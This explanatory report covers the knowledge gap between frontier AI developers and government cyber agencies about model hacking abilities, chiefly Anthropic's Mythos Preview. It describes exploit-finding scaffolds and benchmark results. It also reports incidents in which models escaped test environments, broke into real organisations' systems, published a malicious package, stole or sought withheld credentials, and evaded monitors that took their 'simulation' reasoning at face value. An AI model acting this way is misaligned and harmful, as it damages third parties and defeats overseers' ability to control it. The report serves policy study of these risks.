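# Information asymmetry between frontier AI developers and government cyber agencies about what models can do

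## The models, the agencies and the meaning of information asymmetry

Information asymmetry between frontier AI developers and government cyber agencies is a gap in knowledge about what AI models can do. The developers are the private companies that build the most capable models, and the agencies are the government offices that spy, fight or defend in computer networks. Some frontier models can find and exploit flaws in software, and the company that builds one can test it before anyone outside has it. Most public evidence about the gap comes from the United States and the United Kingdom in 2025 and 2026, and much of it relies on anonymous officials.

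On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could repair their systems. Two weeks later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, still did not have the model, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

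Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, while the Commerce Department's AI testing unit was reportedly testing the model itself. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), also citing two anonymous sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA got full access only around June 10, a US official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Until then, CISA had gone about nine weeks without being able to try the model on the networks it protects. The official added that even after CISA got access, the White House cyber office had not set clear terms for using the model.

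### Models, flaws and exploits

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that a developer trains on enormous amounts of text and then improves by rewarding successful answers. The developer does not write the resulting abilities line by line. Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview specifically to break software, and they attribute its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer, too, therefore has to test a model to learn what it can do.

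A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make the program do things its makers never intended. If the people who maintain the software do not know about the mistake, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. After disclosure it becomes an N-day, a term that *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses for publicly disclosed flaws that only some devices have patched. The paper describes N-days as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can study the patch to locate the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it.

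An exploit is working code or input that uses a flaw to get an attacker something they want, such as control of another person's machine. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service. The flaw only allows a few stray bytes to be written into memory, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to build a working attack on it. Attackers often need several limited capabilities of this sort, called exploit primitives, and must join them into a chain that runs from first contact to full control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing was that Mythos Preview could both make the primitives and assemble the chain.

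Public statements sometimes blur the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a milder account from an anonymous official, in which the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise. That does not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, and it is unclear from the public record whether Rudd was describing the discovery of vulnerabilities or actual break-ins.

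### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs tools, such as a command line or a debugger, and a scaffold. The scaffold is a program that passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back to the model and repeats this until the task ends. A model working in such a loop is an agent, a system that pursues a goal with some autonomy, usually over many steps.

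Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check, adding debugging code where that helped. It repeated these steps as needed, then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration exploit. To keep hundreds of copies of the agent from finding the same bug, the researchers pointed each copy at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most promising on a scale of 1 to 5. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth pursuing.

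This procedure works equally well for attack and defence, but a defender sends the report to the software's maintainers, while an attacker keeps it. Defense One noted that, within government, civilian agencies can use such a model to find weaknesses in their own systems, while operators in the intelligence community and the Defense Department can use it to speed up hacking.

Developers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and account checks. These safeguards also make it harder to measure what a model can do. When a model declines to write an exploit, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have written the exploit.

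Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, turn them into working attacks and carry out the steps of an intrusion. Security analysts often describe those steps using the "cyber kill chain", a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Operational capability is what a state can do against real targets with a model, its tools, its operators and its existing access. In September 2025, Withers found a wide gap between test results and operational use, as sophisticated attacks still took months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. Models have improved greatly since then, but a developer who tests one in a sealed container still learns little about any particular foreign network.

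### Elicitation

How capable a model looks depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out its best performance through prompting, tools, training and computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it would perform with better elicitation. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the model's best possible performance. Testers can only try harder and see how much the results improve.

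Computing is the easiest of these inputs to quantify. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they stress that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Suppose that each run independently has the same chance *p* of finding such a flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a tester who pays for ten runs will find the flaw about 1% of the time. With a hundred runs the figure is just under 10%, and with a thousand it is about 63%. The formula is only a rough guide, because each agent starts from a different file and real runs therefore differ. Still, it shows how two organisations with the same model and scaffold can reach opposite views of the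 danger simply because one of them paid for more runs.

A developer also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and can retrain the model for a particular task. An outside tester who can use the model only through an interface usually has fewer options for retraining it.

### The agencies

The government offices that deal with cyber operations and AI testing have different jobs, and each needs to learn different things about a model from its test results.

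| Office | What it is for | Attacks, defends or tests |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems | Breaks into foreign networks for intelligence; defends; tests models |
| US Cyber Command | Runs the US military's operations in cyberspace | Attacks and defends |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Defends civilian government networks and advises critical infrastructure | Defends |
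| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Tests AI models for the Commerce Department; bore the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | Tests |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), US | Coordinates US cyber policy from the White House | None of these; it coordinates |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models for the British government | Tests |
| GCHQ, UK | Collects signals intelligence for Britain | Breaks into foreign networks for intelligence; supports offensive operations; defends through its cyber security centre |
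| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | Protects British networks and advises companies and the public, as part of GCHQ | Defends |

A single briefing from a developer is unlikely to satisfy every agency, because they need to know different things. A Cyber Command planner wants to know whether a model can help produce a reliable exploit against a specific foreign system. CISA staff want to know which flaws attackers are about to find in the software that power plants and banks run. Testers at CAISI or UK AISI need results they can compare across successive models.

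How a state groups these agencies also affects which of them learn what. The NSA and Cyber Command share one head, so information can pass easily between the US government's main electronic spies and its military hackers. CISA is separate from them, in the Department of Homeland Security. Britain's national cyber defense agency is part of its signals intelligence agency.

Testing models is a newer job for the NSA. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, but he names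 no source for this. If he is right, the NSA already sees a good deal that public accounts of government testing leave out.

### What information asymmetry means

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. The textbook example is a used-car sale, where the seller has driven the car for years and the buyer has not. In the relationship between a developer and an agency, the agency may be a customer or a tester, or it may belong to a state that wants to restrain what the company does.

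Information is "relevant" in this definition if it bears on a decision that somebody has to make. A company knows many things about its own data centres that no agency will ever need to act on, and that information is not relevant here. Asymmetry also depends on the question and the time. In April 2026 Anthropic knew far more than CISA about how Mythos Preview behaved across many pieces of software, but it could not have known what the model would find in a given federal network without access to that network.

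Economists distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information is a fact about the thing itself, such as the state of a car's engine or the abilities of a model. Hidden action is conduct that the other party cannot observe, such as how carefully an insured customer drives.

An example of hidden information comes from the second half of 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The models' ability to find such weaknesses was hidden information until the companies reported the findings to the US government. The companies say they reported promptly, but they have chosen not to publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot check how long the information stayed hidden.

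The same episode may involve hidden action. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A pause is hard to verify from outside because the experiments run on the company's own computers under its own security. However, the NSA may know which companies stopped, even if VandeHei does not. Hidden action also covers how hard a developer looked for dangerous abilities and what it does with its internal-only models, which it uses but has not released.

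Hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. A developer can fix hidden information by sharing a test result. Hidden action is harder to fix, and it can also make the result unreliable. For example, a company could truthfully report that it tested a model and found no serious offensive capability, whether it spent a month trying hard to elicit one or only an afternoon. An agency that cannot see the effort behind the report cannot tell how far to trust it, so it needs records of the testing or a test of its own.

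Shared ignorance is a different condition, in which neither the developer nor the agency knows what the model can do. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that their model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later they described Mythos Preview, which wrote exploits readily without specific training to do so. Before anyone had tested Mythos Preview, even a fully candid company could not have told CISA what the model could do. Some ignorance also remains after testing. Carlini and colleagues called their published findings a lower bound on the vulnerabilities and exploits that would come to light over the following months. More disclosure does not reduce shared ignorance, so someone has to do more testing.

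Outsiders can easily confuse secrecy towards the public with an information gap between company and state. On December 2, 2026 the NSA, CISA and ONCD announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. VandeHei dates the private talks behind these warnings to the summer, so some agencies knew of the weaknesses months before the public did. The companies and the government consulted on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge from the first warnings how serious the threat was.

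This makes the gap hard to judge from public documents. An agency may keep quiet whether it knows nothing or a great deal. A public warning is also weak evidence of what an agency knows. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies joined the December call for faster migration to new encryption, but the companies' joint statement mentions reports only to the US government. The allied agencies may have received the details from Washington, or they may have endorsed the warning without seeing its basis.

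### The claim that developers know more

People who say that developers know more than agencies about what models can do are relying on four premises:

1. Developers have the model first.
2. Developers elicit more from it.
3. Developers see more of its use.
4. Agencies cannot make up the difference by access, testing or staff.

There is good evidence that developers have models before agencies do. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that, according to more than two dozen anonymous sources, Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. Both companies have since confirmed on the record that unreleased models were involved in their cryptographic discoveries. But the value of a head start depends on what a developer does with it, and the head start would shrink if agencies received models during training instead of shortly before release.

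Developers plausibly also elicit more, because they know the model and own the computers. But professional hackers might get more out of a hacking tool than the engineers who built it. One observation by Carlini and colleagues weakens both arguments. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of running code on a remote machine, left it overnight and had a complete working exploit in the morning. If elicitation has become that easy, an agency's shortage of AI specialists and the NSA's abundance of hackers both matter less than they did.

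A developer that hosts its own model can see what customers ask it to do, including customers who are trying to misuse it. Agencies can't see this unless the developer shares it. But an agency that runs a model on a classified network may be able to withhold its records from the developer. Those records would show how the model performs against real targets, so the agency could know more than the developer about that performance.

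The claim depends most on the premise that agencies cannot catch up. Even if the other three premises are true, the gap might last only until a competent agency tests the model itself. The premise also has to be judged separately for each agency. In April 2026 it fitted CISA, which had no access to Mythos Preview and had lost more than a third of its workforce, according to Axios. It fitted the NSA much less well, because the NSA was already using the model. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and personnel both to attack-test top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

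## What a developer knows about its own model

A developer starts learning about a model before it is finished. During training, Anthropic saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the report of test results published with the announcement, early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use the model widely. Outsiders cannot get this kind of warning on their own, because the snapshots are on the developer's computers. The developer can share them, though. Before the announcement, Anthropic gave versions of Mythos Preview to outside testers, some of them in government.

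Anthropic also makes a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. When the ordinary model refuses a request, the developer can give this version the same request to see whether the model is capable of it. The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April were better placed than most outsiders to learn what the model could do, because Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block them. By default, the results in the system card come from the finished model with its safeguards on, so the company may have seen stronger results than it published.

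Scaffolds are the easiest of a developer's tools to copy. A competent security team with access to the model could rebuild the simple scaffold used for the April results. Anthropic's record of past results is harder to match. Carlini and colleagues regularly test its models on the same roughly one thousand open-source projects, so they can spot a sudden improvement. An outsider can start its own series of tests, but only with models that the developer has released or shared.

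The cost of computing is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and turned up a number of important flaws besides the 16-year-old one. The two main cryptography results that Anthropic published in July cost about $100,000 each at the prices it charges customers. An agency could have paid for the same searches, but only once it had the model.

A developer's own staff see behaviour in everyday use that tests miss. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), developers usually use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. Some versions searched a computer's memory for credentials that the company had deliberately withheld, and found them. Anthropic admits that it did not know how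 risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests did not imitate long working sessions on networked computers well.

Outsiders can study how a company uses its own models only if the company agrees. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies took part in the pilot, so the need for permission limits outside evaluators more than a lack of skill does.

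A developer that hosts its model can also see what customers do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and surveillance. Such cases show what real attackers manage to do with a model, which tests in a container cannot show. Outsiders cannot reproduce the usage logs behind these cases, though Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". The logs cover only people who use the company's service, so they omit attackers who run downloadable models on private machines, and Anthropic can describe only the misuse it caught.

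### Mythos Preview before the announcement

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, exactly six weeks before the company announced it. This gave Anthropic a six-week head start over partners that got the model on announcement day, plus whatever it had learned from the snapshots. Some outside testers and pilot users had the model before the announcement. CISA didn't get full access until about June 10, some 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

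The company mainly compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model. One test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. The model received a set of crashes in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and had to turn them into an exploit that could run its own code. In another test, each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in the thousand open-source projects. An entry point is a place where outside data comes into a program. The researchers graded the worst crash the model could cause on five levels, from a simple crash to one that lets the attacker decide what the program does next. In a third test, the public benchmark CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it.

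| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits from the Firefox 147 flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181, with partial control in 29 more |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels in open-source projects | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers in the same projects | None | 10 |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws | 67% | 83% |

The model got moderately better at reproducing flaws and far better at exploiting them. The Firefox figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of separate flaws. Anthropic found that almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two bugs. With those bugs removed, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and overall it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which a real attacker would have to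 get through, so it measures how reliably the model can do one difficult step of an attack.

Results on real software are closer to what an agency needs. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write an attack that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and exploited it with no human help after the first request. The exploit lets anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers.

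Anthropic also reported thousands of further flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. It did not confirm most of them by hand. Instead, it extrapolated from 198 reports reviewed by outside contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. At the time, the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld nearly all the details and published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, nobody else can tell whether the flaw is as serious as the company believes.

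Anthropic also learned where the model failed. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defence. All its successful Linux attacks started from an account on the machine. For an agency deciding which systems to repair first, knowing about these failures may be as useful as knowing about the successes. The failures are less conclusive, however, because more attempts or a better prompt might succeed.

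### Models that stay inside the company

Mythos Preview is unusually well documented because Anthropic chose to publish. Much less is on record about models that developers have kept to themselves. Mills, whose anonymous sources described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones, also reported that recent advances had surprised researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Her sources named cybersecurity as one of the areas, and said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the replies she quotes, neither spokesperson disputes the account of how strong the models are.

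No one has published cyber results that quantify "far more powerful." Some of the people who spoke to Mills want their companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how strong the current ones are. But the general claim has public support, because an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mythos Preview became good at hacking as a by-product of general improvement, so a much stronger general model would probably also be a better hacker. Only the companies, and any agency they have given access, could know how much better.

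The gap can also change quickly. In September Anthropic said that an internal research model involved in that summer's test incidents was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which it had already given to outsiders. If the research model was Anthropic's best at the time, the gap between internal and outside models grew from almost nothing to large in a few months. But Anthropic may have had better models that it did not mention.

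According to Mills, people at the companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models and reserve them for internal use. So far, a developer's head start in knowing what a model can do has ended when customers and agencies got the model. If the companies stop releasing these models, the head start could last indefinitely, and agencies will know only what the developers show them. A 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers predicted this, arguing that a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. It called for the US government to require more disclosure about internal models and to test them earlier in development. If VandeHei's account is correct, the NSA has already begun examining unreleased models.

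### What a developer can miss

A developer does not know what to look for in a model just because it has the model first. On July 28, 2026, sixteen weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental, and nobody was relying on it to protect real data.

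HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could reach until Mythos Preview found one. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

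The search took about 60 hours and $100,000. The researcher who ran it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly helped the agents keep track of their ideas. Anthropic had found the attack by June, when it told HAWK's designers. The model could presumably already find the attack in April, when Anthropic announced the model and more than 40 organisations began using it, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else knew this because no one had yet run the search.

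The company's other main result shows how easily a test can end too soon. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Cryptographers study weakened versions of AES that scramble the data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. In the first runs, the model made no serious attempt and repeatedly answered that nothing easy was left to find. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the model could not do it. One researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting. After that and a few more prompts, the model worked for days and found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, between 200 and 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still far too slow to matter in practice.

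Checking the result was harder than finding it. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, after spending several hundred hours learning the field. Anthropic wrote that it was reaching the limits of its own knowledge. For a time, the company did not know whether its model's discovery was real. Professional cryptographers would presumably have checked it faster.

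A developer can also overlook what is already in its own records. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a zero-day and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but they had one because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

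The earliest of these incidents was in April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until the review in July. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the intrusions either. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library that most Python users install their tools from. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

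On September 9, Anthropic revised its July account and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed because the search skipped a set of transcripts. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for others and found nothing else as serious. In July it had blamed the incidents mostly on faulty test set-ups, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that their targets were real, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its pre-release testing had not indicated that the models would behave this badly.

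These break-ins mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so they reveal little about the upper limit of the models' hacking skill. They do weaken the premise that developers see more of their models' use. Anthropic held the transcript of the January attack for about seven months before anyone there knew what it contained. A developer learns what is in its logs only when somebody reads them, and with hundreds of millions of transcripts, other models do most of the reading. When the company tried out one set of monitors, they concluded from Mythos 5's own reasoning that the environment was simulated, and they missed its attack.

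Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident in government testing. UK AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model a connection. In the system card for two later models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to its own increased uncertainty after the incidents.

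METR was less sure still when its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had little confidence that the company's methods would have revealed a greater danger, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed it. If the main reassurance is that a model cannot do much harm, that reassurance depends on how well its capabilities have been measured, and the HAWK result came from a model whose makers had already tested it at length.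 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

METR later got much wider access but did not become much more certain. This work was about how much AI speeds up AI research, not about hacking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic cut some of the evidence METR's staff saw for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from the published version, including most of what they had found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. An agency that obtained every internal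 document might likewise be left with questions the developer has not resolved.

### The public trend

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, doubts that secrecy was the main problem. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), his written testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, he argued that the cyber skills of the newest models continued a trend that anyone could have followed for years. In early 2025, researchers forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. He described a similar trend in finding security flaws. An AI agent found and patched a flaw in a widely used database in a 2024 government competition,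 university researchers found 15 zero-days with commercial models in spring 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that summer. He suggested that any policymakers who were caught off guard had not been paying enough attention.

Much of Meserole's account is right. An official who followed public results in 2025 had good reason to expect that models would soon find many serious flaws, and could have asked for staff and money on that basis alone. Meserole speaks for the industry, and his account that nothing came as a surprise fits his recommendation that government build on existing voluntary channels. But the dates and scores he cites are public, and his position doesn't make them less accurate.

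However, they are mostly about writing software and finding flaws. Mythos Preview improved most sharply at exploiting flaws, where its predecessor had a success rate near zero. Cheng and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, called this a step-change. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check the company's claims and also found a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Someone extrapolating from public results in March 2026 would probably have been about right on the model's ability to find flaws but badly underestimated its ability to exploit them.

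Anthropic also had private reasons to expect a departure from the trend. It combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single measure of general capability. On that measure, its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where the analyst divides the two periods. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely. The company traced the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers, which it will not describe publicly because competitors could use them. An official could therefore have plotted the public trend correctly without knowing that a private discovery was about to change it.

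As models improve, public trends are also getting harder to follow, and more of the evidence about the models is private for good reasons. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard public set of hacking exercises, and a test can't measure further improvement once models reach the top score. Meserole himself warned that many public cyber benchmarks are close to this point. Anthropic has turned to testing whether its models can find unknown flaws in real software, and it has to keep the details of those flaws secret until someone fixes them.

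CISA could have concluded from the trend in 2025 that it should hire people and prepare for a flood of vulnerability reports. But it would have needed the developer's secret information to know in March 2026 that the model had arrived, or which programs had the flaws.

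## What a cyber agency knows that a developer does not

The best objection to the claim that developers know more is that it leaves out what agencies keep secret. By April 2026 Anthropic knew how reliably Mythos Preview could turn certain browser flaws into exploits. It presumably did not know which browsers a given foreign ministry used, whether the NSA was already inside that ministry's network, or how quickly its defenders would notice an attack. Without those facts, nobody can say how useful the model would be in an operation.

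### Operational capability

A developer can measure much of a model's offensive cyber capability in a sandbox. But operational capability is a property of a state, not of a model, and a developer can see very little of what contributes to it.

Offensive missions often depend on understanding the target's defences, as Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* noted when Anthropic announced the model. An exploit written for one version of a program may fail against the next, so operators have to find out what software the target runs and how its owner has configured it. The NSA can learn some of this from the foreign communications it intercepts, but it collects more than its analysts can read. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said it was looking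 at how AI could help it "triage so much more". An agency can therefore hold information that none of its staff know about, as can a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts.

An agency may also have a foothold, meaning that its hackers already have access to a network. It may have working exploits too, since US agencies stockpile them.

A developer that doesn't know which footholds and exploits an agency already has cannot tell how much its model would add. Suppose an operation has three stages: the hackers reach a machine, exploit it, and stay unnoticed until they have what they want. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model raises the chance of exploiting the machine from 20% to 80%, and the hackers stay unnoticed half the time. If a foothold lets them reach the machine 90% of the time, the operation's chance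 of success rises from 9% to 36%. Without a foothold, they might reach it only 10% of the time, and the chance of success rises from 1% to 4%. If the agency already had an exploit that worked on that machine 80% of the time, the model adds nothing. A developer's tests can measure only the chance of exploitation, and only on the developer's own copy of the software.

Anthropic's tests on Firefox and on open-source projects did not measure stealth. In a container, a failed attempt wastes only a little computing. On a live target, one crash might alert the defenders. If they then found the exploit and reported the flaw, the exploit would soon stop working on other targets. Operators can reduce this risk by rehearsing on a copy of the target's system, but they need good intelligence to build an accurate copy.

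The NSA also has legal authority to break into foreign networks for intelligence, while a company that did the same would ordinarily be committing a crime, so Anthropic can't test its model that way. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May that a planned contract between the NSA and Anthropic would bar use of the model on Americans' data and did not include the "any lawful use" wording the Defense Department had demanded. If the NSA runs the model on a classified network, Anthropic may have no way of checking that the agency respects the bar. This would be a hidden action problem with the roles reversed, since the company would be unable to observe what the agency does.

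The objection is right that developers lack knowledge that matters. Outsiders can't easily judge how much it matters, because the government classifies nearly all the evidence. This knowledge also helps some agencies far more than others. CISA does not break into foreign networks, so it has no footholds or stockpile to offset a developer's knowledge, although it should know federal networks better than any AI company does. Even the NSA cannot work out from its own operations what an unfamiliar model can do. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

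The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge is also moving. Planning an intrusion, moving through a network and hiding the traces once required experienced operators. If a model can do this work, a developer who tests it learns something about operations, but still won't know which networks the state's hackers are already in.

### The exercise on classified systems

In the first half of 2026, US intelligence agencies tried Mythos on some of their most sensitive systems. They did so under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access to the model for defensive work. The results could have shown how a model's skill translates into break-ins on real networks, but the public has only brief, second-hand and conflicting accounts of them.

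Senator Warner gave the most dramatic account at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, when he described break-ins within hours. He attributed the claim to General Rudd, the NSA's director. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. On June 23, the anonymous official in Finley's Associated Press report said only that the model had identified flaws within hours.

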